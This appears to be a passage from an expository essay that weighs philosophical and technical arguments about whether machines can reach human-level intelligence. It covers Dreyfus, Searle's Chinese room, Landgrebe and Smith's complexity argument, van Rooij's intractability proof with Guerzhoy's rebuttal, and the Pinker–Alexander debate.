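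*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) was the most thorough of the early rebuttals, and also very rude. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard, since a person betting on a horse race usually doesn't know about the goldenrod either. He also accused Dreyfus of concluding that a problem was unsolvable whenever one method failed, and of never asking whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Finally, he argued that the way thinking feels doesn't show how a machine must work, just as someone looking at a clear blue sky sees no trace of the separate cells in the retina.

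Although Papert was right about the logic, Dreyfus was largely right about the programs, since nobody managed to write a satisfactory list of rules for common sense or for recognising a face. A reviewer of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books identified the principle he rejected, that solving complex problems takes only more of whatever solved the simple ones. Dreyfus had good reason to reject it for programs made of hand-written rules.

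### Dreyfus and chess

According to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, Dreyfus claimed in 1965 that no computer program could beat even a ten-year-old at chess. His paper does describe a ten-year-old novice who beat one program in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus also wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was mocking the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

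In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game, and the only comment it added was Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known a strong program was about to appear.

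Dreyfus's defence holds for that sentence but not for the whole paper. The paper classes chess and go as "uncomputable games", and its summary states that significant developments in such areas must await computers of an entirely different sort. Dreyfus did concede that for a finite game the objection was only practical, since a computer could in principle calculate every line of play. He also wrote that only experiment could determine how far faster machines and better programs would get. But he thought the limit was near, and he called continued optimism close to self-delusion.

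The brothers were still citing chess in 1984. That year David Levy, a British international master, beat the program Cray Blitz by four games to none, and said that a computer's defeat of a world champion was a lot further away than he had thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirteen years later, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, so Dreyfus could still say that it did not play as people do. That is true, but his claim is then about how people play chess and no longer sets a limit on how well a computer can play.

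### Learned networks

Dreyfus drew his conclusion about what digital computers could do from one kind of program, and neural networks are another kind. In an essay in *Daedalus*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted two schools of AI. One took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic. The other, which led to today's language models, took learning as its model and relied on statistics.

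A language model learns in training to take account of whatever in a text tends to matter for its predictions, so nobody has to give it a list of the facts that might affect a horse race. Nor does it need a fixed meaning for each word. It represents every word in a passage by a long list of numbers and adjusts each list in many successive stages according to the others. By the end, the numbers for "bank" differ depending on whether the passage is about a river or a loan. Because the model refines its representations of the words and their context together, it avoids the circle that Dreyfus described.

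Dreyfus was therefore right that explicit rules would not produce a sense of relevance, but wrong that digital computers could not have one. Every step a network takes on such a computer is an exact operation on definite numbers. Papert had anticipated this when he wrote that a symbol can be perfectly definite even when what it represents is indefinite.

The argument about the body is harder to judge. A language model has no body, yet it answers many everyday questions that depend on knowing what is relevant. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus can reply that the model learned this from text written by people with bodies, and could never have learned it alone. This may well be true, but an ability learned from others can be just as useful. Dreyfus's view is more plausible for physical skills, such as handling unfamiliar objects, because text is a much poorer guide to them. But engineers can build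 robots, and a network on a digital computer can learn from a robot's movements. His argument is therefore only a reason to expect that some abilities will be difficult to learn without a body.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) considered a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't state this. Schank's program could give such answers because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the stories, and Searle set out to refute that claim.

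Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shapes. The rules tell him which characters to hand back when he receives others. Without his knowing it, one batch is a story, another is background information and a third is questions, so the characters he hands back are answers. Searle supposed that the rules become so good, and he so practised, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Yet he is doing everything a computer running the program would do, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

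The device that printed sentences about whales is in much the same position as the man. Searle would say that its sentences have meaning only in the minds of the people who use the device.

The best-known answer is the *systems reply*, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and the paper he works on, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle also thought the reply would imply that far too many things have minds. The stomach, for example, can be described as processing information, but nobody supposes that it understands anything.

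Searle's response assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him can. Computers give some reason to doubt this. When one computer imitates another, the imitated machine may run a chess program even though the host's own instructions contain nothing about chess. Similarly, the rules in the man's head might produce an understanding of Chinese that he has no access to in English. Searle objected that the Chinese part of him would know only that one squiggle follows another, but that describes what the man knows. The Chinese part, if there is one, can discuss hamburgers at length. This does not prove that it understands, and Searle was right that his opponents cannot assume it does just because the answers are good.

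The story also leads people to imagine a man with a manageable book of rules. A language model with a hundred billion weights performs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions to produce each fragment of a word. A man who did one every second without sleeping would need more than six thousand years to produce a single fragment. Searle could reply that speed makes no difference to the principle, and he may be right. But many people are confident that nothing in the room understands Chinese, probably in part because they picture something far too simple to answer the questions.

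Another answer, the *robot reply*, is that the symbols lack meaning only because nothing connects them with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle responded by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. Searle also noted, correctly, that anyone who gives the robot reply concedes that a program is not enough by itself. This matters to a philosopher who defends the program alone, but an engineer can accept it and add a camera. As with the systems reply, the question is whether the man's ignorance shows that the whole system, here the robot, understands nothing.

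Searle made a similar argument about simulated brains. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a vast network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together should understand Chinese. He argued that such a simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but leaves out whatever power the brain has to produce understanding.

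Searle's argument is about whether a machine understands. It sets no limit on how well a machine can perform, since Searle assumes from the start that its answers are good. He even agreed that it would be rational, even irresistible, to think that a robot that behaved just like a person had a mind, until one learned that it was only running a program. He also left open whether materials other than brain tissue could produce understanding.

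Searle called the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind "strong AI". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Lucas uses the same term for the view that people could build a machine with all of a person's cognitive abilities. Someone could accept Searle's case against the first view and still expect such a machine within a few years. Understanding and consciousness may also be separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject Searle's link between them might hold that a program can produce understanding without consciousness.

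In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker concluded that Searle's Chinese room merely explores how English speakers use the word "understand". People hesitate to apply the word to something as slow and strange as a man shuffling characters, but that may have more to do with the word than with the room. This dismisses Searle a little too quickly, since he could ask, without using the word, whether the room has anything like what a reader has when a story makes sense. But a patient whose illness the room diagnosed correctly would get the right treatment either way.

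## The arguments from complexity and from the difficulty of learning

A person can accept that no law of physics forbids a machine from equalling the brain and still expect that nobody will ever build one. Fodor, the philosopher whom Pinker credits with naming the computational theory of mind, wrote in a published 2005 reply to Pinker that "possible in principle bakes no bread", since flying pigs are possible in principle too. Two recent arguments go further and are meant to show that human engineers cannot build such a machine. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the mathematical models a thinking machine would need to run. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues quote Fodor's remark in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) and argue that no machine could learn to behave like a person from examples in a realistic amount of time.

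### Models of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case at length in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). They restated it and answered objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They argue that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer could reproduce the behaviour of a mind only if someone had an adequate model of the mind. But human intelligence, they say, is the product of a *complex system*, and mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence, however fast it is.

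In what they call a complex system, the parts keep affecting one another, energy flows in and out, the effect of an event depends on its context, and the range of possible states does not stay fixed. They count every organism as a complex system, and all of inanimate nature too. A mechanical clock may have hundreds of parts, but they call it a logic system because equations describe how it runs.

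Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they think everything that happens in the brain is physical. They argue that nobody can get the equations and starting conditions a computer would need to calculate what a complex system will do, not that a computer couldn't do the calculation if it had them. Their claim is therefore about what is feasible, although they present it as one about mathematical impossibility.

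### One player and many players

The formal part of the argument depends on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a fair die thousands of times will average about 3.5, and so will thousands of people who each roll it once.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum. The equivalent factor for a single round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, so in the long run a single player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts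 with $100, the two averages soon move far apart:

| Rounds played | Average over all possible outcomes | A player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players account for the high average. After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven has more than the original $100, so the average is a very bad guide to what will happen to any one player.

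### From the gamble to training data

Machine learning also relies on averages. Training reduces a network's average error on a set of examples, and its builders hope that the average error on new cases will be about as low. Statistical theory supports this hope if the examples and the new cases come from the same fixed *distribution*, meaning that each kind of case is as common in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the conditions of use will always differ from those of training. If they are right, a low error in training doesn't guarantee a low error in use, and nobody can collect an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

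Changing conditions are a real problem, but a different one from non-ergodicity. A network that has learnt to recognise road signs from summer photographs may fail when snow covers the signs. In the gamble, a player's wealth never settles around a stable average, yet the rule is the same in every round. A program given a few hundred rounds of one player's results could work out the two factors and estimate the odds. It could then predict fairly well how the crowd's average will grow and how a typical player will fare. Conditions can also change when every process is ergodic, as when someone replaces a fair die with a loaded one. Landgrebe and Smith warn that their example is simple and does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make complex systems impossible to model.

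These arguments also move too quickly from saying that success isn't guaranteed to saying that failure is certain. Someone who learned to drive in one country has no guarantee of coping with the roads in another, but most people manage.

### What a network can represent

Supporters of neural networks often appeal to the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko proved in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. For any rule that turns numbers into other numbers without sudden jumps, and any margin of error, a network with just one layer of units between input and output can match the rule to within that margin over a limited range of inputs. In the simplest case, one unit produces a smooth step, and two units produce a bump by stepping up and then down. Enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any curve, much as a row of narrow bars can. So if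 intelligent behaviour follows some such rule for turning what a person perceives into what the person does, some network can approximate it as closely as required.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. This is correct, and is their best point about the theorem. They also say that the theorem covers fixed rules over a limited range, whereas people meet an open-ended variety of situations and may not follow any stable rule. The point about stable rules is less convincing. If a person answers the same question differently on Monday and on Friday because of something that happened in between, a network's input can include that event, just as a language model's input includes the earlier part of a conversation. In any case, Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks' capacity to represent the right rule is not the limiting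 factor, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can find that rule.

They have three objections to Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. First, the principle is a conjecture, and they think modern physics does not support it. Second, applying it to a brain would require knowing the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings, and nobody could measure all that. Third, even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one course of events in a non-ergodic system, so it would not be a model that predicts an open environment.

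Their point about measurement is a strong argument against a perfect copy, but Chalmers's emulation only has to approximate the brain's behaviour. Their point about prediction is much weaker, since a real brain can't reliably predict an open environment either, and Turing had already argued that a machine can match a brain's abilities without following the same course.

### Whether the machine has to copy the brain

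Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that the only way to engineer an intelligence comparable to people's is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, rejected this premise because the goal of AI is to do what the brain does, by whatever means work. He compared their argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough.

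Rapaport also thought that they set the standard too high. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof. People are not perfect drivers, and he thought the important question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total. They complain that a computer may miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes do these things too. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, wrote that machines can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. The comparison is good, but it also helps their opponents. Forecasts are useful although nobody can model every gust of wind, and a machine that predicts the weather as well as a human forecaster equals her without needing a model of her brain.

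Rapaport noted that saying mathematicians "cannot" model complex systems might mean either that they currently know of no method or that no method is possible. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, and they compare their result with Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but they have no such proof. They cite the opinions of eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, that the necessary mathematics will never exist. In 2026 they still stated this as a belief, writing that they "do not think" the human mind can create it. They may be right, but people who knew only medieval mathematics could hardly have foreseen calculus.

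Landgrebe and Smith's account of the brain raises a further difficulty. They say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. As materialists, they must accept that at least one arrangement of matter can do this, and natural selection produced that arrangement without a mathematical model. They could answer that engineers, unlike natural selection, need a model before they can build. But people who train a neural network don't begin with a model of how it should think, because the training finds the weights. Landgrebe and Smith regard the trained network as itself a very large implicit model and expect it to fail too, mainly because they think the training data can never be adequate. That reason again depends on the doubtful step from non-ergodicity to failure.

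Their views on conversation are easier to check against events. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that the behaviour in human dialogues cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can emulate it and AGI is impossible. They did expect useful dialogue systems that fell far short of this. In the 2022 book they said that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT came out the same year. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, although they still make mistakes that a person would not. Landgrebe and Smith call language models partial models, but partial models have done far more than they expected, which makes it less important that a complete model is out of reach.

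Much of the 2026 paper is about faults in the standard tests on which AI companies report high scores. Landgrebe and Smith admit that these faults don't prove their thesis that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They also admit that AI models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. Yet they predict that properly renewed tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences of words absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since chatbots cope with long messages, nearly all of which are new sequences of words. The prediction is more serious if it means that machines will fail at new *kinds* of problem.

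### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues accept the computational theory of mind for the sake of argument, and so grant that some algorithm behaves as people do. They ask how long it would take to find such an algorithm by learning from examples.

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If the time grows as the square of the size, a problem twice as large takes four times as long. The time for an intractable problem grows much faster, as it does with the method in logic that lists every combination of true and false. The researchers claim that their problem is *NP-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large family whose solutions are easy to check, but for which nobody has found a fast general method.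 Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as time allows. Each example pairs a situation, which they represent as a string of *n* binary digits, with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might display any of 10 of them in a given situation. Random choice succeeds 1% of the time, so a program that managed 1.1% might be good enough. In symbols, the program has to choose suitable behaviour with a probability of at least

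|*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where |*B*| is the number of possible behaviours, |*B*ₛ| is the number that suit situation *s*, and ε(*n*) is the small margin. The engineer doesn't even have to find such a program every time, as long as the chance of finding one is not negligible. Neither this chance nor the margin may shrink faster than some fixed power of *n*.

The other conditions also make the engineer's task easier. The examples contain no errors, the engineer may use any learning method anyone ever invents, and a suitable program certainly exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be even harder for real engineers.

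### How the proof works

The proof uses an artificial problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone receives strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must work out which of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

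Now suppose that someone had a fast learning method that always succeeded at Dr Ingenia's task. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, and run the learning method on them.
2. Test the resulting program on new strings.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise answer that none does.

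If a perfect program exists, the learning method will very probably find one that beats chance, and if none exists, there is nothing for it to find. The procedure would therefore give the right answer quickly. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such learning method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They extend this to single abilities such as language and perception, and say that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable. They call present systems "decoys" that do not meet even the low standard in their theorem. They write that anyone who thinks an AI system is very human-like is not testing it critically enough.

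This last remark makes it hard to see what evidence they would accept against their claim. Their standard is low, and chatbots seem to beat chance by an enormous margin, since a chatbot's reply to a question is often suitable and a random string of letters almost never is. A defender could answer that intractability describes how the work grows as situations become larger, so success with fairly small ones does not contradict the claim. That is true, but an NP-hardness result does not specify the size at which the work becomes unmanageable. That size could be larger than any situation people deal with.

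### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

The most important objection is that the proof is not about human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things. In their informal account, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A learning method that works on human behaviour may fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case its existence would not contradict Hirahara's result.

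Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, illustrated the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Someone could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet" throughout the proof without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although a neural network did so with great success in 2012. It would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling dark pictures from bright ones.

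The theorem concerns the *worst case*. For any fast learning method, some set of data defeats it. Such data might come from a scrambling function that cryptographers designed so that nobody could find the pattern. Computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some rules are easy to follow but intractable to learn. The theorem doesn't show that human behaviour is such a case, just as a class of puzzles can be hard without every puzzle in it being hard. Guerzhoy noted that human behaviour is full of structure. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess.

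Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's task easier than that of real engineers by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that can learn from any data. Nobody knows whether her task is easier or harder overall, so the argument does not establish a minimum difficulty for the real one.

### Possible repairs

A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical definition of it, which nobody has. Guerzhoy considered whether someone could avoid needing one by arguing that people can follow any algorithm with pencil and paper, so some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as anything can be. He replied that people would write down the intermediate steps, which might make the behaviour much easier to learn. If the examples left these steps out, the task would become artificial. Neither machines nor people can learn to predict messages that someone has enciphered with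 a secret random key, so this isn't evidence that people can do something machines can't.

A proof would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more readily than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet suits photographs because it checks every part of the picture for the same small patterns. Practical learning methods all make assumptions of some kind, and much of the skill in designing them lies in choosing assumptions that suit the data. Van Rooij and colleagues, however, presented their theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", in a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature.

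A child learns a language in a few years from a limited number of examples, with a brain that evolution has prepared for the task. If the computational theory of mind is true, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then at least one computational system has an inductive bias that makes human language learnable. Language models learn from far more words than any child hears, but it is still an open question whether engineers can find a bias that works as well or make up for its absence with more data.

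Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raised a more general doubt. Arguments from intractability usually assume that P ≠ NP. He argued that if no physical process could produce language users in a realistic time, then their appearance on Earth was either an almost unbelievable piece of luck or a sign that P = NP, and he found the second clearly easier to believe. This is a reasonable reply to someone who says that producing such creatures is intractable by any method, but van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour. Evolution did not use such samples or have to match them, so one can accept both the theorem and P ≠ NP without supposing that anything very unlikely happened.

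Guerzhoy did not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agreed with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues were right to object when people treated it as certain just because it is possible in principle. Their other main concern was for their own science, where they fear that psychologists will mistake chatbots for theories of human thought. They use the word "makeism" for the belief that building a mind is enough to explain one. Van Rooij repeated the warning when she and Guest published an article on the subject in 2026, saying in a Radboud University announcement that researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". Psychologists can take this advice whether or not the proof is sound, because a machine could equal people at every task and still work too differently to explain how people think.

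## The argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be scaled up

Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, of which a mouse has a little, a person has more and a future computer could have any amount. Forecasters of superintelligence often assume this. If they are wrong, more computing power would not necessarily make a machine better than people at everything, and "smarter than a human" may not even have a clear meaning. Pinker has never relied on a proof that the mind is too complex to model or too hard to learn.

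### Mechanisms for particular problems

In Pinker's view, an intelligent system is a mechanism, or a collection of them, that solves some problems and not others. His research on language provides an example. English speakers form the past tense of "walk" by adding an ending, a rule that works on any new verb. They have to memorise "brought" separately, and a child who can't recall it applies the rule and says "bringed". On Pinker's account, even this small part of language uses both a rule and memory, and neither helps people recognise a face. A sympathetic blog post, *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), connects his doubts about AI with this work on verbs.

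Pinker applied the same approach to language models in an essay that Aaronson published on his blog in June 2022. The two mostly discussed OpenAI's GPT-3. Pinker separated the psychological question of whether people think as such models do from the engineering question of whether making the models bigger is the way to improve them or whether they also need different mechanisms. GPT-3's blunders impressed him more than its abilities did, while Aaronson was more impressed by its abilities. They had a second exchange in July, about intelligence and superintelligence themselves.

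In February 2023 Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that artificial general intelligence is as incoherent as a "general machine". He said people can fantasise about a superintelligence that deduces how to make everyone immortal, just as they can picture Superman's flight and X-ray vision, but imagining such powers doesn't make them physically possible. In his view, real intelligence consists of algorithms for particular kinds of problem in particular kinds of world. He thought people would probably always have "devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others". He told the New York Times much the same in 2025, in remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*. He said that no automatic, omniscient solver of every problem exists, and called the current systems "very impressive gadgets".

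The comparison with a general machine is less damaging than it sounds. No device is good at both flying and washing clothes, because the two jobs need different shapes and materials. Mental tasks don't conflict in this way on a computer, which can store one program for chess and another for translation and run whichever it needs. Turing described this universality, which makes a computer a general machine in one clear sense. Pinker could fairly answer that someone still has to find the programs. But if intelligence is a set of algorithms, a computer with a large enough set could do everything people do. On his view the human brain is itself such a set, and that view doesn't imply that a machine's set must stay smaller or worse.

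He is right that nothing can solve every problem. But a machine could outdo every person who ever lived and still fail to solve most of the problems that anyone could state.

### Einstein at high speed

Aaronson answered the charge of incoherence with the example of Albert Einstein with his thinking greatly speeded up. Anyone who can make sense of Einstein can make sense of the same mind running a thousand times as fast, which would get through forty years of thought in about fifteen days. This is Vinge's weak version of a superhuman mind, and it requires no scale of intelligence. The example gives "far more capable than any person" a meaning, which is enough to answer the charge, though it doesn't prove that anyone can build such a mind.

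Speed would not help equally with everything, however, and Pinker has a better argument about knowledge. He restated it in 2026, after Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged him in September to a public debate on the dangers of AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and gave his arguments in writing. His first argument, which Alexander quoted in his own open letter, was that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals through dull and clever people to a machine that knows everything. Pinker wrote that any intelligent system is instead good at some problems and not at others, and that it can get knowledge of the world only by observation and experiment.

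Einstein's work shows how far scientific progress depends on new observations. In 1915 his general theory of relativity explained why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, a discrepancy astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. He needed no new measurements for this, so he would have found the explanation sooner if he had thought faster. But the theory also predicted how much the sun bends starlight, and however fast Einstein had thought, astronomers would still have had to wait for an eclipse to test that, as they did in 1919.

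Many of the problems people most want to solve are like the eclipse. A drug company that wants to know whether a pill prevents heart attacks over five years generally has to give it to people for five years. Pinker's argument is therefore strong against the idea that a machine could work out how to cure every disease within days of being switched on, and against any version of the singularity that depends on this. But it doesn't distinguish machines from people, who also have to observe the world. A machine could read every published result and direct thousands of experiments at once. In mathematics and games such as go, it hardly needs to observe anything, because it can check its own proofs or play against itself.

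### Ranking uneven abilities

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more exact version of Pinker's complaint. They criticise what they call the linear model, the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", performing some tasks at a superhuman level and others poorly, and making occasional errors that few people would make, even in its best subjects. General intelligence, as they define it, is the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of surroundings. It comes in degrees, but a system may do well with some goals and surroundings and badly with others.

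Anyone who wants a single number has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose that a person and two machines have these invented scores out of 100:

| | Proving theorems | Translating | Diagnosing a leaking sink | Average | Average if the sink counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Machine A | 98 | 95 | 20 | 71 | 58 |
| Machine B | 99 | 97 | 80 | 92 | 89 |

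Machine A scores slightly higher than the person on a plain average, but far lower when the sink counts double. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any choice of such weights is arbitrary. If so, there is no fact about whether Machine A has reached human level, and they are right about machines like it. But Machine B beats the person at every task, so it scores higher whatever the weights are. We can therefore call it more capable than the person without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity.

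Superintelligence, as most writers define it, would be a more extreme version of Machine B. The definition is vague in borderline cases because someone has to decide which tasks count, but it doesn't require measuring intelligence on a scale.

Ben Garfinkel and eight colleagues had parodied the argument in 2017 in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a mock argument that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Alexander used the joke against Pinker. A snake may be many feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing in it, so by the same reasoning nobody should say that anything is bigger than anything else. Since a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, Alexander concluded that such words are ambiguous in close cases but useful in extreme ones.

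The parody is a good reply to the charge that the idea is "incoherent", but it doesn't address Pinker's doubt that machines will get so far ahead. A cruise ship is longer, taller, wider and heavier than a person. The dispute is over whether a future machine will exceed people as thoroughly. Pinker could accept "smarter than people" as a fair description of such a machine and still expect never to see one.

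Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a system with strange intelligence will sometimes fail at something obvious, so a foolish mistake doesn't by itself show that it lacks outstanding general ability. On this view, GPT-3's blunders were weaker evidence than Pinker took them to be. A high score on one kind of test doesn't show broad ability either. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this obviously doesn't establish human-level AGI.

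### Whether people are general

People have gaps in their abilities too. Nobody can dodge a ball while hovering or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, conclude in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult to write. Evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and people believe their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

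Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had objected to this claim in 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men said it confuses general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. On their view, the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people never have enough of these, and that with finite memory, time and attention they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

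Each side is right about its own definition. A person with a pencil and endless paper can follow any algorithm, as Turing's clerks did, but Carlsen couldn't carry out a chess program's calculations that way during a game. Neither kind of generality matters much for comparing machines with people. To equal people, a machine has to do what people do, which includes medicine, plumbing and law but covers only a narrow range of the possible problems.

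Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it states that no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a binary string. If every continuation counts equally, the next digit is 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, so any rule for guessing is right half the time. A machine that is good at everything is therefore impossible. But in the real world some patterns are more common than others, so a learner with a suitable inductive bias can do much better than chance. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, and people can still learn subjects such as medicine.

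Goldfeder and colleagues reject the term AGI but still want to build machines that surpass people. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns a new task. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that concentrates on fewer tasks can put more of its resources into each. The difference might not matter to an employer, because a set of specialised machines that together covered every human job would replace people as completely as one general machine.

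### The common factor in test scores

Alexander's main reply to Pinker does not depend on a definition of intelligence. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will exceed people. Robbins (2026) asked "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary in the novelist's voice. The question would be a serious difficulty if a model's abilities rose and fell separately, but Alexander's answer is that they mostly rise together.

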